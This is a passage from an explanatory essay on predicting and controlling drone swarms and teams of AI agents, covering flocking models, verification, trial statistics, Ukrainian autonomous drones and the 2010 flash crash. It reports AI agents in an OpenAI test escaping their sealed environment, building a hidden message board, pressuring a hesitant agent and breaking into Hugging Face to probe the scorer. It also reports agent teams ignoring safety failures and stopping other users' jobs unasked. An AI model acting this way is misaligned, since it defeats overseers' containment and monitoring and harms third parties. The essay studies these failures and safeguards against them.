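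Testers also have to decide which response is right. Veluwenkamp distinguishes the reasons that motivate people from the reasons they actually have. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because they mistakenly believe it will rain has a motive but no good reason. A coordinator who misreads a map and sends the drones to the wrong riverbank is in the same position. Veluwenkamp thinks systems should track the good reasons. A swarm that did so might disobey the coordinator, and a tester who saw this would have to work out whether the swarm or the coordinator was mistaken.

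It is easier to test whether machines follow immediate instructions than whether they serve a purpose. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio tried to turn tracking into design requirements for cars that can switch between human and automated driving. They arranged a driver's reasons on a scale, from the intention to steer right to the plan to get home and be rested for work the next day. A tester can easily check whether thirty drones fly to the riverbank when told to, but can't check whether they serve the purpose of the rescue until people agree on what that purpose implies when, for example, one hiker is easy to reach and three others may be buried.

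*Meaningful human control* (2021) noted that nobody had yet specified general properties that would help designers put tracking and tracing into practice in different settings, and tried to do so. Five years later, Longo still lists as an open question how to tell meaningful control of a swarm from merely procedural control. For a rescue flight, it may be enough to test a short list of reasons, such as helicopters, power lines, people who wave and ground that no drone has searched. An armed swarm in a town would also have to respond to surrender, wounds, a fighter picking up a child and many other things its testers might not think of.

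## Whether group behaviour can be predicted well enough to authorise

Testers can't anticipate every situation an armed swarm might meet, so whoever authorises one has to rely partly on evidence from other situations. Wood, who defends weapons that nobody can call back, and the ICRC, which wants to ban unpredictable ones, both require users to foresee a weapon's effects. How much they disagree in practice depends on how well engineers can predict those effects. Many swarms could meet both standards if engineers can produce good evidence about group behaviour, but hardly any would otherwise.

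### A flock with a threshold

Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, introduced what became the standard model of flocking in 1995. Particles move at a constant speed inside a square whose edges wrap around, so a particle that leaves on the right reappears on the left. At each step, a particle takes the average direction of all the particles within a fixed radius, including itself, and adds a random error:

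θ(t+1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ + Δθ

Here θ is the particle's direction, ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ is the average direction within radius r, and Δθ is a random angle between −η/2 and η/2. The number η measures the noise. To measure the order of the whole group, Vicsek and colleagues add up the velocities of all N particles and divide the length of the result by N times their common speed v:

vₐ = |Σvᵢ| / (Nv)

If every particle moves the same way, vₐ is 1. If their directions are random, it is close to 0.

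When the noise η is 2 radians, a particle can turn up to 57 degrees to either side of its neighbours' average direction at every step, so nobody can predict where it will be after a few dozen steps. The group is easier to predict. When the particles are dense and the noise is low, nearly all of them end up moving the same way, even though they start at random positions with random directions. Which way they go is also a matter of chance, so a forecaster could predict that they will move together but not in which direction. If there were a school to the north of a real swarm, that forecast would not help anyone decide whether to authorise the swarm.

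The order disappears when the noise reaches a critical level, η*. At a density that gives each particle little more than one neighbour on average, Vicsek and colleagues put η* at about 2.9, which allows errors of up to 83 degrees either way. Just below that level, they found

vₐ ∝ (η* − η)^0.45

Raising the noise from 10% below the threshold to 1% below it removes almost two-thirds of the remaining order. Forecasts also get worse as the noise approaches the threshold. In most of the simulations, the uncertainty was too small to show on a graph, but near the threshold, groups of 4,000 and 10,000 particles settled slowly and fluctuated so much that the results for neighbouring noise levels overlapped.

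Physicists still disagree about whether the order fades away or collapses. *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) supports a gradual change, which persisted in simulations of up to 131,044 slow-moving particles. According to *Transient phases in the Vicsek model of flocking* (2018), later work showed that the change is abrupt. It can also involve hysteresis, meaning that the group's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. *Mechanism of the Nonequilibrium Phase Transition in Self-Propelled Particles with Alignment* (Yan, 2024) still treats the nature of the transition as an open problem. If a swarm had a similar threshold with hysteresis, its operator might not be able to recover the formation by restoring the earlier conditions.

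The threshold also moves with the density and size of the group. A swarm could cross it because wind made the drones' headings less accurate or because losses thinned the group, even if every remaining drone followed its rule perfectly. Developers who know where the threshold lies can keep the swarm well away from it. But Vicsek's particles have no size and never collide, so developers have to find the threshold for their own swarm rather than take it from the model.

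### Simulation

The usual way to look for such thresholds is to simulate the swarm thousands of times with different starting positions, weather and faults, and count the failures. The resulting failure rate applies to the real swarm only if the simulator reproduces whatever causes real failures.

*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) compared a simple simulator, a more detailed one and real robots. In a fire-exit scenario, the rates at which robots entered a red or amber zone differed across all three. The researchers had expected this, partly because the simulators handled movement and collision avoidance differently. The simple simulator was still useful because it showed that the robots were avoiding obstacles more often than they were doing their main tasks, which could eventually leave all of them busy and none making progress.

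### Proofs about swarms of any size

A simulation can miss a rare sequence of events. Model checking avoids this because software examines every state that a mathematical model can reach, to see whether a stated property always holds. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of robots. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, modelled robots that each run along a separate track and stop when a slightly inaccurate sensor gives a reading of 3 or more. With 90 robots, an ordinary model checker was still building the model after an hour.

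They avoided this problem by using a cutoff, a group size at which checking a property shows whether it holds for every larger group. In their class of models, a property that mentions two robots holds for any larger number if it holds for two. The robots are identical, so any pair can represent every other, and adding robots doesn't change what a pair can do. Checking two robots took less than a tenth of a second and proved that, in a group of any size, when one robot has stopped, all the others are in the target area. The others may not have stopped too, because their sensors may give different readings.

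This shortcut excludes much of what makes swarms difficult. If everything about a thousand robots can be learned from two, nothing new can emerge as the group grows. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio therefore studied properties that depend on the number of robots. For example, a simple rule might keep ten flying robots in formation but fail when an eleventh joins. They call a property emergent if there is some number t such that every swarm of t or more robots has it. Their procedure either finds such a number or shows that large enough swarms lack the property. The number may not be the smallest possible, but a developer can use it to extend a result from thirty robots to three hundred. The proof assumes identical robots that update at the same moment and move on a finite grid whose edges wrap around.

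Real robots rarely act at the same moment, so Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, allow them to act at different times. Their software tracks a few robots individually and, for the rest, records only which states contain at least one robot. Any property that holds in this simplified model also holds in every larger swarm. A failure is inconclusive, because the model may include behaviour that no swarm of any actual size would show.

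No method can determine for every swarm whether it is safe. In *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017) studied robots that move between a fixed number of places arranged in a ring. They proved that when the robots act at different times, no program can decide for every algorithm and every size of ring whether the robots are safe. A program can decide this when the robots act in step, and for one class of algorithms when they act at different times. A developer may still be able to prove that a particular swarm is safe, but may have to design it to make the proof possible.

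Proofs can also cover faults. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes a method that adds faulty robots to a model until the swarm stops meeting its specification. It also reports that the partial failure of a robot caused more trouble than total failure. Neighbours can fill the gap left by a crashed drone, but a drone with dead motors and a working radio might keep them waiting beside it. The survey concludes that developers need to combine several specialised methods to be highly confident in a swarm's software.

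### Building a controller from its specification

Developers can also start from the specification and have software produce a controller that obeys it. *Multi-Operator Control of Connectivity-Preserving Robot Swarms* (Miyauchi, 2024) does this with supervisory control theory. The developer describes what a robot can do as a set of separate events, such as joining a team or passing on a message, and writes rules about which events may follow which. Software combines the two into a supervisor, which blocks events that would break the rules, and can generate the robot's code from it. The method guarantees that the robots keep to the rules and don't reach a state from which they can't finish. It also reveals contradictory rules before anyone builds a robot.

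The guarantee holds only if separate events describe the system well enough. It also doesn't show whether the rules were the right ones. Miyauchi's robots form a radio network between people working in different places, and people can pass robots to one another along it. The evidence that the networks used close to the smallest possible number of robots came from simulations with up to six people and 144 robots, not from the theory. In a rescue swarm, a supervisor could likewise guarantee that no drone starts a descent before it has checked for power lines, but the developer would have to measure how much of the valley the group covers.

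### Assembling the evidence

These methods produce different kinds of evidence, and someone has to combine them into a case for letting the swarm operate. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, propose a procedure for doing so, which they adapted from guidance on machine learning. Their example is a swarm that stores and fetches coats at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. It has six stages:

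1. Identify hazards for the whole swarm, such as robots blocking an important route.
2. Turn the hazards into measurable safety requirements.
3. Decide what information each robot will have, and which tests would represent real use.
4. Design rules for the individual robots and test whether the group behaves as intended.
5. Verify that behaviour against the safety requirements, by proof, simulation or physical tests.
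6. Put the software into the real robots, test them in realistic settings, and record where their behaviour may differ from the earlier tests.

One requirement is that fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery area at any time. Another is that a robot must move at less than 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a guest. None specifies which robot fetches which coat, so the procedure requires outcome-level predictability. It also sets operating limits, including a dry floor and no more than four boxes and robots per square metre.

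Following AERoS guarantees only that someone has asked these questions and recorded the answers. Abeywickrama and colleagues had not yet worked through a complete example, and they left out robots that learn individually. Some of their requirements would be very hard to test. One allows an increase of less than 0.1% in high-speed collisions when a tenth of the robots lose communication. Random counts vary by roughly their square root, so it would take about eight million collisions with the fault, and as many without it, to distinguish a 0.1% increase from chance. A swarm would take a very long time to produce that many, because another requirement allows less than one such collision a day.

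### How many trials are enough

Suppose a swarm completes N independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that the trials leave plausible, the 95% upper bound:

p ≈ 3/N

To show that a swarm fails less than once in 10,000 missions, developers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total. At 40 minutes each, 30,000 rescue flights would take one swarm more than two years of continuous flying. Ten demonstrations without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%.

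A flight of thirty drones should be counted as one trial of the group, because the drones run the same software in the same weather. A thousand such flights without a group failure include 30,000 individual drone flights, but they show only, with about 95% confidence, that the group fails in fewer than about 3 missions in 1,000. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, gives an example of machines failing together: in 2011 a single tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant.

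The trials must also represent real use. Suppose one mission in 100 takes place in conditions that the tests left out, such as dense smoke. Even if the swarm never failed in a million tests, it might fail in all of those missions, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 1%. More trials of the same kind would not lower this upper limit. Simulation makes it practical to run 30,000 trials, but the result then also depends on how well the simulator matches reality.

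The more opportunities a system has to fail, the lower its failure rate must be. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 belonged to a force of 60, while allied aircraft flew 41,000 missions. A review for the Pentagon, quoted by Scharre, estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At one error per million observations, two million observations would produce two errors on average. At that rate, a test programme of 30,000 observations would probably have missed the problem.

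A group of n machines contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs to test, which is 45 for 10 machines and 499,500 for 1,000. Short-range communication reduces the problem. If each of 1,000 drones responds to only six neighbours at a time, at most 6,000 one-way influences are active at once, although the neighbours keep changing. If the drones are identical, testers can also study types of encounter instead of every pair. But testing pairs alone would miss the problems that appear only when three or more drones meet.

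### Conditions that undo the evidence

Evidence about a swarm may not apply in new surroundings, even if the swarm itself hasn't changed. The coat-fetching robots might meet every requirement on a dry floor and collide on a wet one. The weak point of a proof is its model of the surroundings. A proof that drones keep their distance when every message arrives does not show that they will do so in a valley where a third of messages are lost. Developers can include lost messages in the model, but only if they anticipate them.

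An enemy makes prediction harder by looking for the conditions in which the swarm fails. The swarm may pass its tests even if it is confused by a pattern of lights that turns up in one mission in 10,000, but an enemy who discovers the pattern can display it every night. An enemy who knows that the formation breaks up below a certain density can shoot down just enough drones to cause this. Predictability can therefore be a weakness as well as a safeguard, and Scharre calls exploiting it "behavioral hacking". Proofs are more useful than trials against an enemy, because a proof that covers every input in the model also covers the inputs the enemy would choose, as long as the enemy can't do something the model left out.

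If a swarm keeps learning after approval and updates every week, each update would need another 30,000 trials or a proof that it can't affect the properties that matter. Winfield and colleagues suggest gathering further evidence in use, with a governance board monitoring a new swarm closely during a probationary period. After 300 uneventful missions, the board could be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%, though the people near those missions would have borne the risk. The board would return the swarm to probation after a serious accident, and it would make sense to do the same after a major update.

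When swarms from two sides meet, they form a group that neither side has tested. Two swarms of thirty drones contain 870 pairs between them before they meet, and contact adds another 900. Suppose each side's software responds to approaching drones by sending out twice as many. In tests without an opponent, neither swarm does anything alarming. But if one drone strays towards the other side, the swarms respond in turn with 2, 4, 8 and 16 drones, and the fifth response would need 32, more than either side has. If each response takes ten seconds, the swarms reach this point in less than a minute.

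Scharre compares the problem to the stock market, where rival firms are unlikely to share their trading algorithms, so nobody can test beforehand how they will interact. After the flash crash of 2010, American regulators introduced automatic halts for shares whose prices fall too fast, and on one day in August 2015 more than 1,000 halts took effect. War has no regulator to call a halt, so each side has to build limits into its own swarm. A rule that no response may involve more than four drones would stop the escalation in the example, whatever the other side's software did. A model checker can treat the other swarm as part of the environment and let it do anything the model allows. It might show that simple limits like this one hold under those conditions, but it would not show that the mission will succeed.

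### Teams of AI agents

Little of the formal work on swarms applies directly to teams of AI agents. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's proofs apply only to identical agents with a small number of possible states, whereas an agent built on a language model can read and write almost any text. Agents in a team also often have different roles and instructions, so the 499,500 pairs in a team of a thousand might all differ from one another.

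Trials are easier with software agents, because developers can run the actual agents on copies of the software and don't need to simulate wind or radio signals. Thirty thousand trials of a short task may be affordable. However, it is harder to choose tasks that represent real use, since users can ask for almost anything, and developers have to repeat the trials if they replace the underlying model. Developers can also place firm limits on the team, such as which files it may change and how much it may spend. These limits don't depend on predicting what the agents will write to one another, but agents that are good at programming may also be good at getting round them.

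### What developers can assure now

The behaviour of a swarm with fixed rules in familiar surroundings is now easier to predict than the Defense Science Board suggested in 2016, when it warned that the effects of a swarm's adaptive responses would be hard to foresee. Researchers could already prove some properties of simplified swarms at the time. Since then, they have developed a procedure for assuring a whole swarm, systematically compared simulators with real robots, and produced forecasts that operators can use during a mission.

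The premise that collective behaviour cannot be predicted still holds for swarms that learn in the field or face an enemy. Abioye and colleagues note that formal methods such as Kouvaros and Lomuscio's can't give guarantees after deployment, so they turned to live forecasts. In 2025 Winfield and colleagues still saw a need for new ways to specify, verify and validate swarm behaviour.

| Property | Best assurance available now | What it depends on |
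|---|---|---|
| Each drone stays inside the boundary and stops on time | Proof about its controller, with tests of its hardware | A working position sensor and clock |
| The group searches most of the valley | A success rate from trials | The same software and group size, in similar conditions |
| A group property holds for every swarm above a certain size | Proof about a mathematical model | Identical robots that behave as the model assumes |
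| The group causes serious harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 missions | About 30,000 trials without such harm | Trials that are independent and represent real use |
| The group behaves acceptably against an enemy or an unfamiliar swarm | Only the limits that hold whatever the other side does | Limits that the enemy can't defeat |

The limits on each drone hold however the group behaves. These limits may be all the assurance a commander needs over an uninhabited island that holds only enemy radars. In a town, an armed swarm would also have to pick out lawful targets while an enemy tried to mislead it, and no existing method can assure that it would succeed.

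## What operators foresaw and could stop in four cases

People have used such systems without that assurance. Four cases show how much control the people in charge had in practice: two drone attacks in the war in Ukraine, a test of AI agents that ended in a break-in at another company, and a stock market crash in 2010. The evidence is uneven because nearly all public information about the drone attacks comes from a manufacturer or one side in the war.

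### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In 2024, probably around the middle of the year, ten Ukrainian quadcopters flew to the front near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and attacked whatever their software identified as a target. The test became public only in June 2026, after Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described it to New Scientist. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes his summary: "Everything it sees will be killed." He said the drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video.

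Someone, then, authorised the destruction of everything in an area. Kokhanovskyy sounded sure of the result, but an operator who will accept any result doesn't need to foresee much. To launch the drones lawfully, the operators would have needed good reason to think that the area contained no civilians, medics or soldiers trying to surrender. Tom's Hardware doesn't mention any such check. Nobody watched the attack or could have called it off.

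The operators sent piloted drones to find out what had happened. According to Niles, in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, the operators found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. Even if a separate drone hit each soldier and the truck, seven drones are unaccounted for. They may have missed, crashed or struck the same targets, and without video nobody can tell which. A wounded person could also have left before the piloted drones arrived.

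Kokhanovskyy is the only source for all of this. He makes drones, so he has a reason to present them as effective, although he had less reason to invent a test that Ukraine's rules seem to forbid. The government has not confirmed his account, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), and the military did not answer New Scientist's questions. The Small Wars Journal article also warns that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to prove and easier to deny.

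Small Wars Journal and Tom's Hardware describe no coordination among the ten drones, though several accounts call them a swarm. If each drone hunted independently, they were what Verbruggen calls a proto-swarm, and the attack provides no evidence about emergent behaviour. According to Niles, Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial.

### One drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that operators had sent the drone to that petrol station and let its software choose a final target. The developers had reportedly trained the software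 to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building beside the station and exploded there.

The operators could foresee the intended result fairly well, since they had chosen the place and the type of target. The failure was an ordinary one, involving a single drone and its surroundings. The drone was flying in a group of about six, but none of them was transmitting radio signals, so they were probably not coordinating. Engineers could have found this fault by testing a single drone, unlike the problem of the thirty rescue drones circling a campfire.

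Nobody could have stopped the drone on its way in. But a pilot with a live link might not have saved anyone, because steering round the building would have brought the warhead to the propane tanks, where it might have killed more people. Closer supervision of the flight would have made the weapon more accurate, but people endangered civilians before launch, when they chose a petrol station in a city as the target.

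Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, uses both drone attacks to argue that laws based on individual intent no longer work. In Zaporizhzhia, he writes, the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He thinks prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching, and he wants duties for states and liability for the companies that build such weapons. His worry about foresight fits a drone that strays and attacks something unexpected better than it fits the Zaporizhzhia drone, because anyone who sends explosives to a petrol station in a city can foresee that people nearby may die, whichever tank the software selects. His point about missing records is stronger and also applies to Bakhmut.

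Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence that the drone chose its own target, which comes from the Ukrainian side. Investigators found cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They also found small Nvidia computers holding pictures of the terrain and code that showed which kinds of target the drones would attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own. But the wreckage that reporters photographed came from other drones, and a computer of that kind can do many things besides choosing targets. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted with no human in the loop. Ukraine's former defence minister acknowledged that Ukraine has also been testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets.

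### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The best-documented case of emergent behaviour in a group of AI agents began as an OpenAI test in July 2026 of how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The test, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must break into a practice program and bring back hidden data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each one to work alone in a sealed environment without internet access. It had authorised attacks only on the practice programs.

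About 1,200 of the agents found an unauthorised way to leave messages for one another, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

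No one at OpenAI had assigned these agents to a team. They divided up the work themselves, and one sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the rest. METR found that together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

The agents also changed one another's behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had paused because it had reasoned that Hugging Face was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and went ahead. Other agents read the same message board and declined to take part. A tester who ran each agent in isolation would have seen the first agent's doubts but not how easily a message from another agent could overcome them.

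Even someone who had correctly predicted the agents' goal might not have predicted the attack. The agents were trying to get passing scores, and within hours they had a way to produce the hidden data without solving the tasks. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the data. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

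### Warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI did not have to predict any of this from theory, because it had already seen the early stages:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | The information did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board | On-call staff decided not to stop the test |
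| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service | Security staff opened an incident and began repairs |
| 8 July | The repaired service came back | Tests restarted, and agents rebuilt the board the same day |
| 19–20 July | An alert led investigators to the agents | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked them to the break-in |

In June the on-call staff knew that agents were using the board and could have stopped the test, but judged that they didn't need to. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board, and the tests restarted before anyone had worked out what the agents' communication meant.

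OpenAI could have stopped the tests throughout, but it didn't know that it needed to. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company learned of the break-in about a week late. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether its data was safe. OpenAI had days to act, compared with about a minute for the Patriot crews who were watching their system in 2003, but nobody was watching the tests closely enough.

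OpenAI already used software that reads its models' written reasoning and flags bad behaviour, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the software after studying this incident, so it will look better on this incident than on new ones.

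Over the five days covered, the agents sent nearly 600 messages an hour on average, so a person reading them all would have had about six seconds for each, even without reading the agents' private reasoning. A human in the loop could not have kept up, but a human on the loop could have managed if software had picked out the few messages that mattered.

OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity when one of the most severe alerts arrives, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, staff could let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. Half an hour would have been quick enough for a break-in that took days to develop, but it might be too slow for faster agents. OpenAI says it is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

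The sealed environment was an operating limit, and OpenAI had tested it beforehand. It failed because the agents were good at the kind of work needed to get through it. OpenAI had also removed some protections that its public products have, to see what the models could do. In later trials, restoring the standard instructions and surrounding software could make the agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise the systems around them. A good record in the public product would therefore have been weak evidence of how the version under test would behave.

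METR's investigators, including one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 agent transcripts. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems or check the company's claims about what its monitors would have caught. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot.

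### Five seconds in May 2010

Automated systems had surprised their operators by interacting long before AI agents of this kind existed. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American mutual fund company started a program to sell about $4.1 billion worth of futures, in the form of 75,000 contracts whose price follows an index of large American companies. The staffs of the two main American market regulators reconstructed what followed in a joint report that September. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price and however long it took.

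The company could predict how much its program would sell at a given volume, but it apparently failed to predict the volume itself. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and then began selling them to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. A program that sells 9% of volume would respond to that trading by selling about 2,400 more contracts, even though the firms had taken hardly any off the market. The selling rule was reasonable as long as high volume meant there were plenty of buyers, but that afternoon it didn't. The company's previous sale of this size, which also took account of price and time, had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, while this one took about 20 minutes.

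The price of the futures fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Then a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in them for five seconds. Its designers had not predicted this crash and did not need to, because they had set the safeguard to act when the next trades would move the price too far at once. During the pause, selling pressure eased somewhat and more buyers appeared. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover, even though the fund company's program went on selling for about five more minutes.

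The pause may not have ended the crash by itself, since prices might have turned anyway. It applied only to the futures, so trading in individual shares carried on, and more than 20,000 share trades went through at prices over 60% away from where they had been moments earlier. Exchanges later cancelled those trades. A separate halt for the whole stock market required a fall of at least 10%, which the market never reached. The causes of the crash are also not entirely certain. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with contributing to it by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing false orders.

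### Matching the supervision to the surprise

The four cases went wrong for different reasons, so no single form of supervision would have suited them all:

| Case | Source of the surprise | What people could stop | What would probably have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakhmut | Unclear, because nobody recorded the attack | Nothing after launch | Checking the area first, or approving each target |
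| Zaporizhzhia | One machine that failed to clear a building | Nothing after launch | Not attacking that target |
| Hugging Face | Interaction among capable agents | The tests, on any day | Automatic monitoring, and a rule to pause when in doubt |
| Market crash | Interaction among trading programs | Trading, but people were too slow | Similar automatic pauses for individual shares |

Requiring a person to approve each action would have made the most difference near Bakhmut, where ten drones had at most a handful of targets and that person could have judged them over a video link. It would have been useless for the trading in 2010, because the firms would have made thousands more trades by the time a supervisor had read one.

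People had set both the market pause and the sealed test environment as limits in advance, but only the pause held. A trading program can send orders to an exchange but cannot change the exchange's rules, and nobody had built one that would try. OpenAI's agents could reach parts of the system that confined them and search it for weaknesses. A limit is therefore more dependable when it is enforced by something the group cannot affect, such as a drone's battery or a separate computer that can cut the power.

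What happens to a system when it stops also matters. Five seconds without trading cost investors very little, and pausing an AI test delays it and costs some money. A fixed-wing drone can't pause in the air, so its designers have to choose another safe response, such as flying to an empty field. A weapon already on its final approach may have no safe response.

These four cases cannot be used to estimate how often supervision works. They became public because people died, systems broke or a manufacturer wanted to talk about them, while thousands of uneventful missions and tests go unreported. Each case also happened only once, so it is impossible to know what a different form of supervision would have changed. To find out, researchers need to run the same group of systems many times under different forms of supervision.

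### When no agent checks the whole

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied teams of AI agents writing software. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a potentially fatal reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. The researchers made it impossible to meet both. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500. In the final test, 28 of the 100 patients had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14.

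In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a manager agent split it among eight coding agents, all using the same underlying model. The researchers ran most combinations of model and arrangement about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, which means it would miss 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

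Operators could not have predicted these gaps from the single agent's results. They also could not have predicted the gap on one task from the gap on another, since Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on one task and the smallest on another.

Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program to check whether it was safe. When they found that it was missing patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or treat it as another agent's business. This is partly sensible, because an agent that rewrites other agents' work whenever it sees fit could also cause trouble.

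The researchers then tried to repair the teams. Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not close it either. A group chat helped two of the models somewhat. The fix that worked across all five models combined a written statement of the safety goal with one agent that had the job of making sure the finished program met it and could change any part of the code. This resembles making one person in an organisation responsible for a swarm's behaviour, but the experiment involved no people, so it can't show how well a human supervisor would do.

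The word "safety" calls for caution here because Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's balance between catching cases and saving money as the right one. The two goals conflicted, so a team that caught fewer cases also spent less. Most people would agree with the single agent's balance when a missed case means a death, but the team's choice might be reasonable in a task with lower stakes.

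### When every agent serves a different person

The sepsis agents had a common task, whereas *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each worked for a different user but had to share a resource, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. It tested up to five models in 77 scenarios, usually 20 times each, and compared a team of agents with a single coordinator that served every user.

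In the first setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent with a list of computing jobs to run overnight, and the shared budget could not cover them all. The table gives the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible result, for two of the models:

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, able to exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
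| One agent per user, no messages | 7% | 2% |

Larger teams did worse partly because most of their members did nothing. As Sonnet 5's teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%, or fewer than two agents out of 16. Agents built on some other models did too much, and several times a night they stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking. The runs in which this happened usually scored higher overall, so a supervisor who looked only at the total would have seen an improvement and missed the harm to those users.

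More communication was not always better. In the clinic, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar and rebook the people they displaced. Opus 5's agents succeeded in about 70% of cases when they could message one another and in 81% when they could not, though they still had shared patient notes. An operator might easily have assumed that a message channel could only help.

Simple rules prevented many of the failures. Paliskara and colleagues told every clinic agent to find urgent patients a same-day visit, to act on relevant information even if it came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. The success rate with Opus 5 rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. In the computing budget case, adding an agent to direct the others helped teams of every size. One that ranked jobs by value brought teams of 4 and 8 above the coordinator, but not the largest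 teams.

These results bear on the redundancy argument. There is little reason to use a team that does worse than one coordinator, and the simplest way to control its emergent behaviour may be not to use a team. But the clinic agents did better than the coordinator once they had suitable rules, and nobody had to specify which patient would get which appointment. Over-the-loop control worked there much as its supporters hope. However, the researchers wrote the rules after watching the teams fail and tailored them to each setting, although a lead agent with clear priorities helped in two of the four settings.

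An instruction that prevents failure in one group can cause it in another. The sepsis teams failed because agents kept to their own tasks when they should have considered the group's work as a whole. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so because they had left their own tasks for a collective project. Telling agents to stick to their own tasks would have helped OpenAI but made the sepsis program worse. Operators who don't yet know which way a group tends to fail can give one agent or person limited powers and responsibility for the group's work as a whole, and keep the means to stop the group where its members can't reach it.
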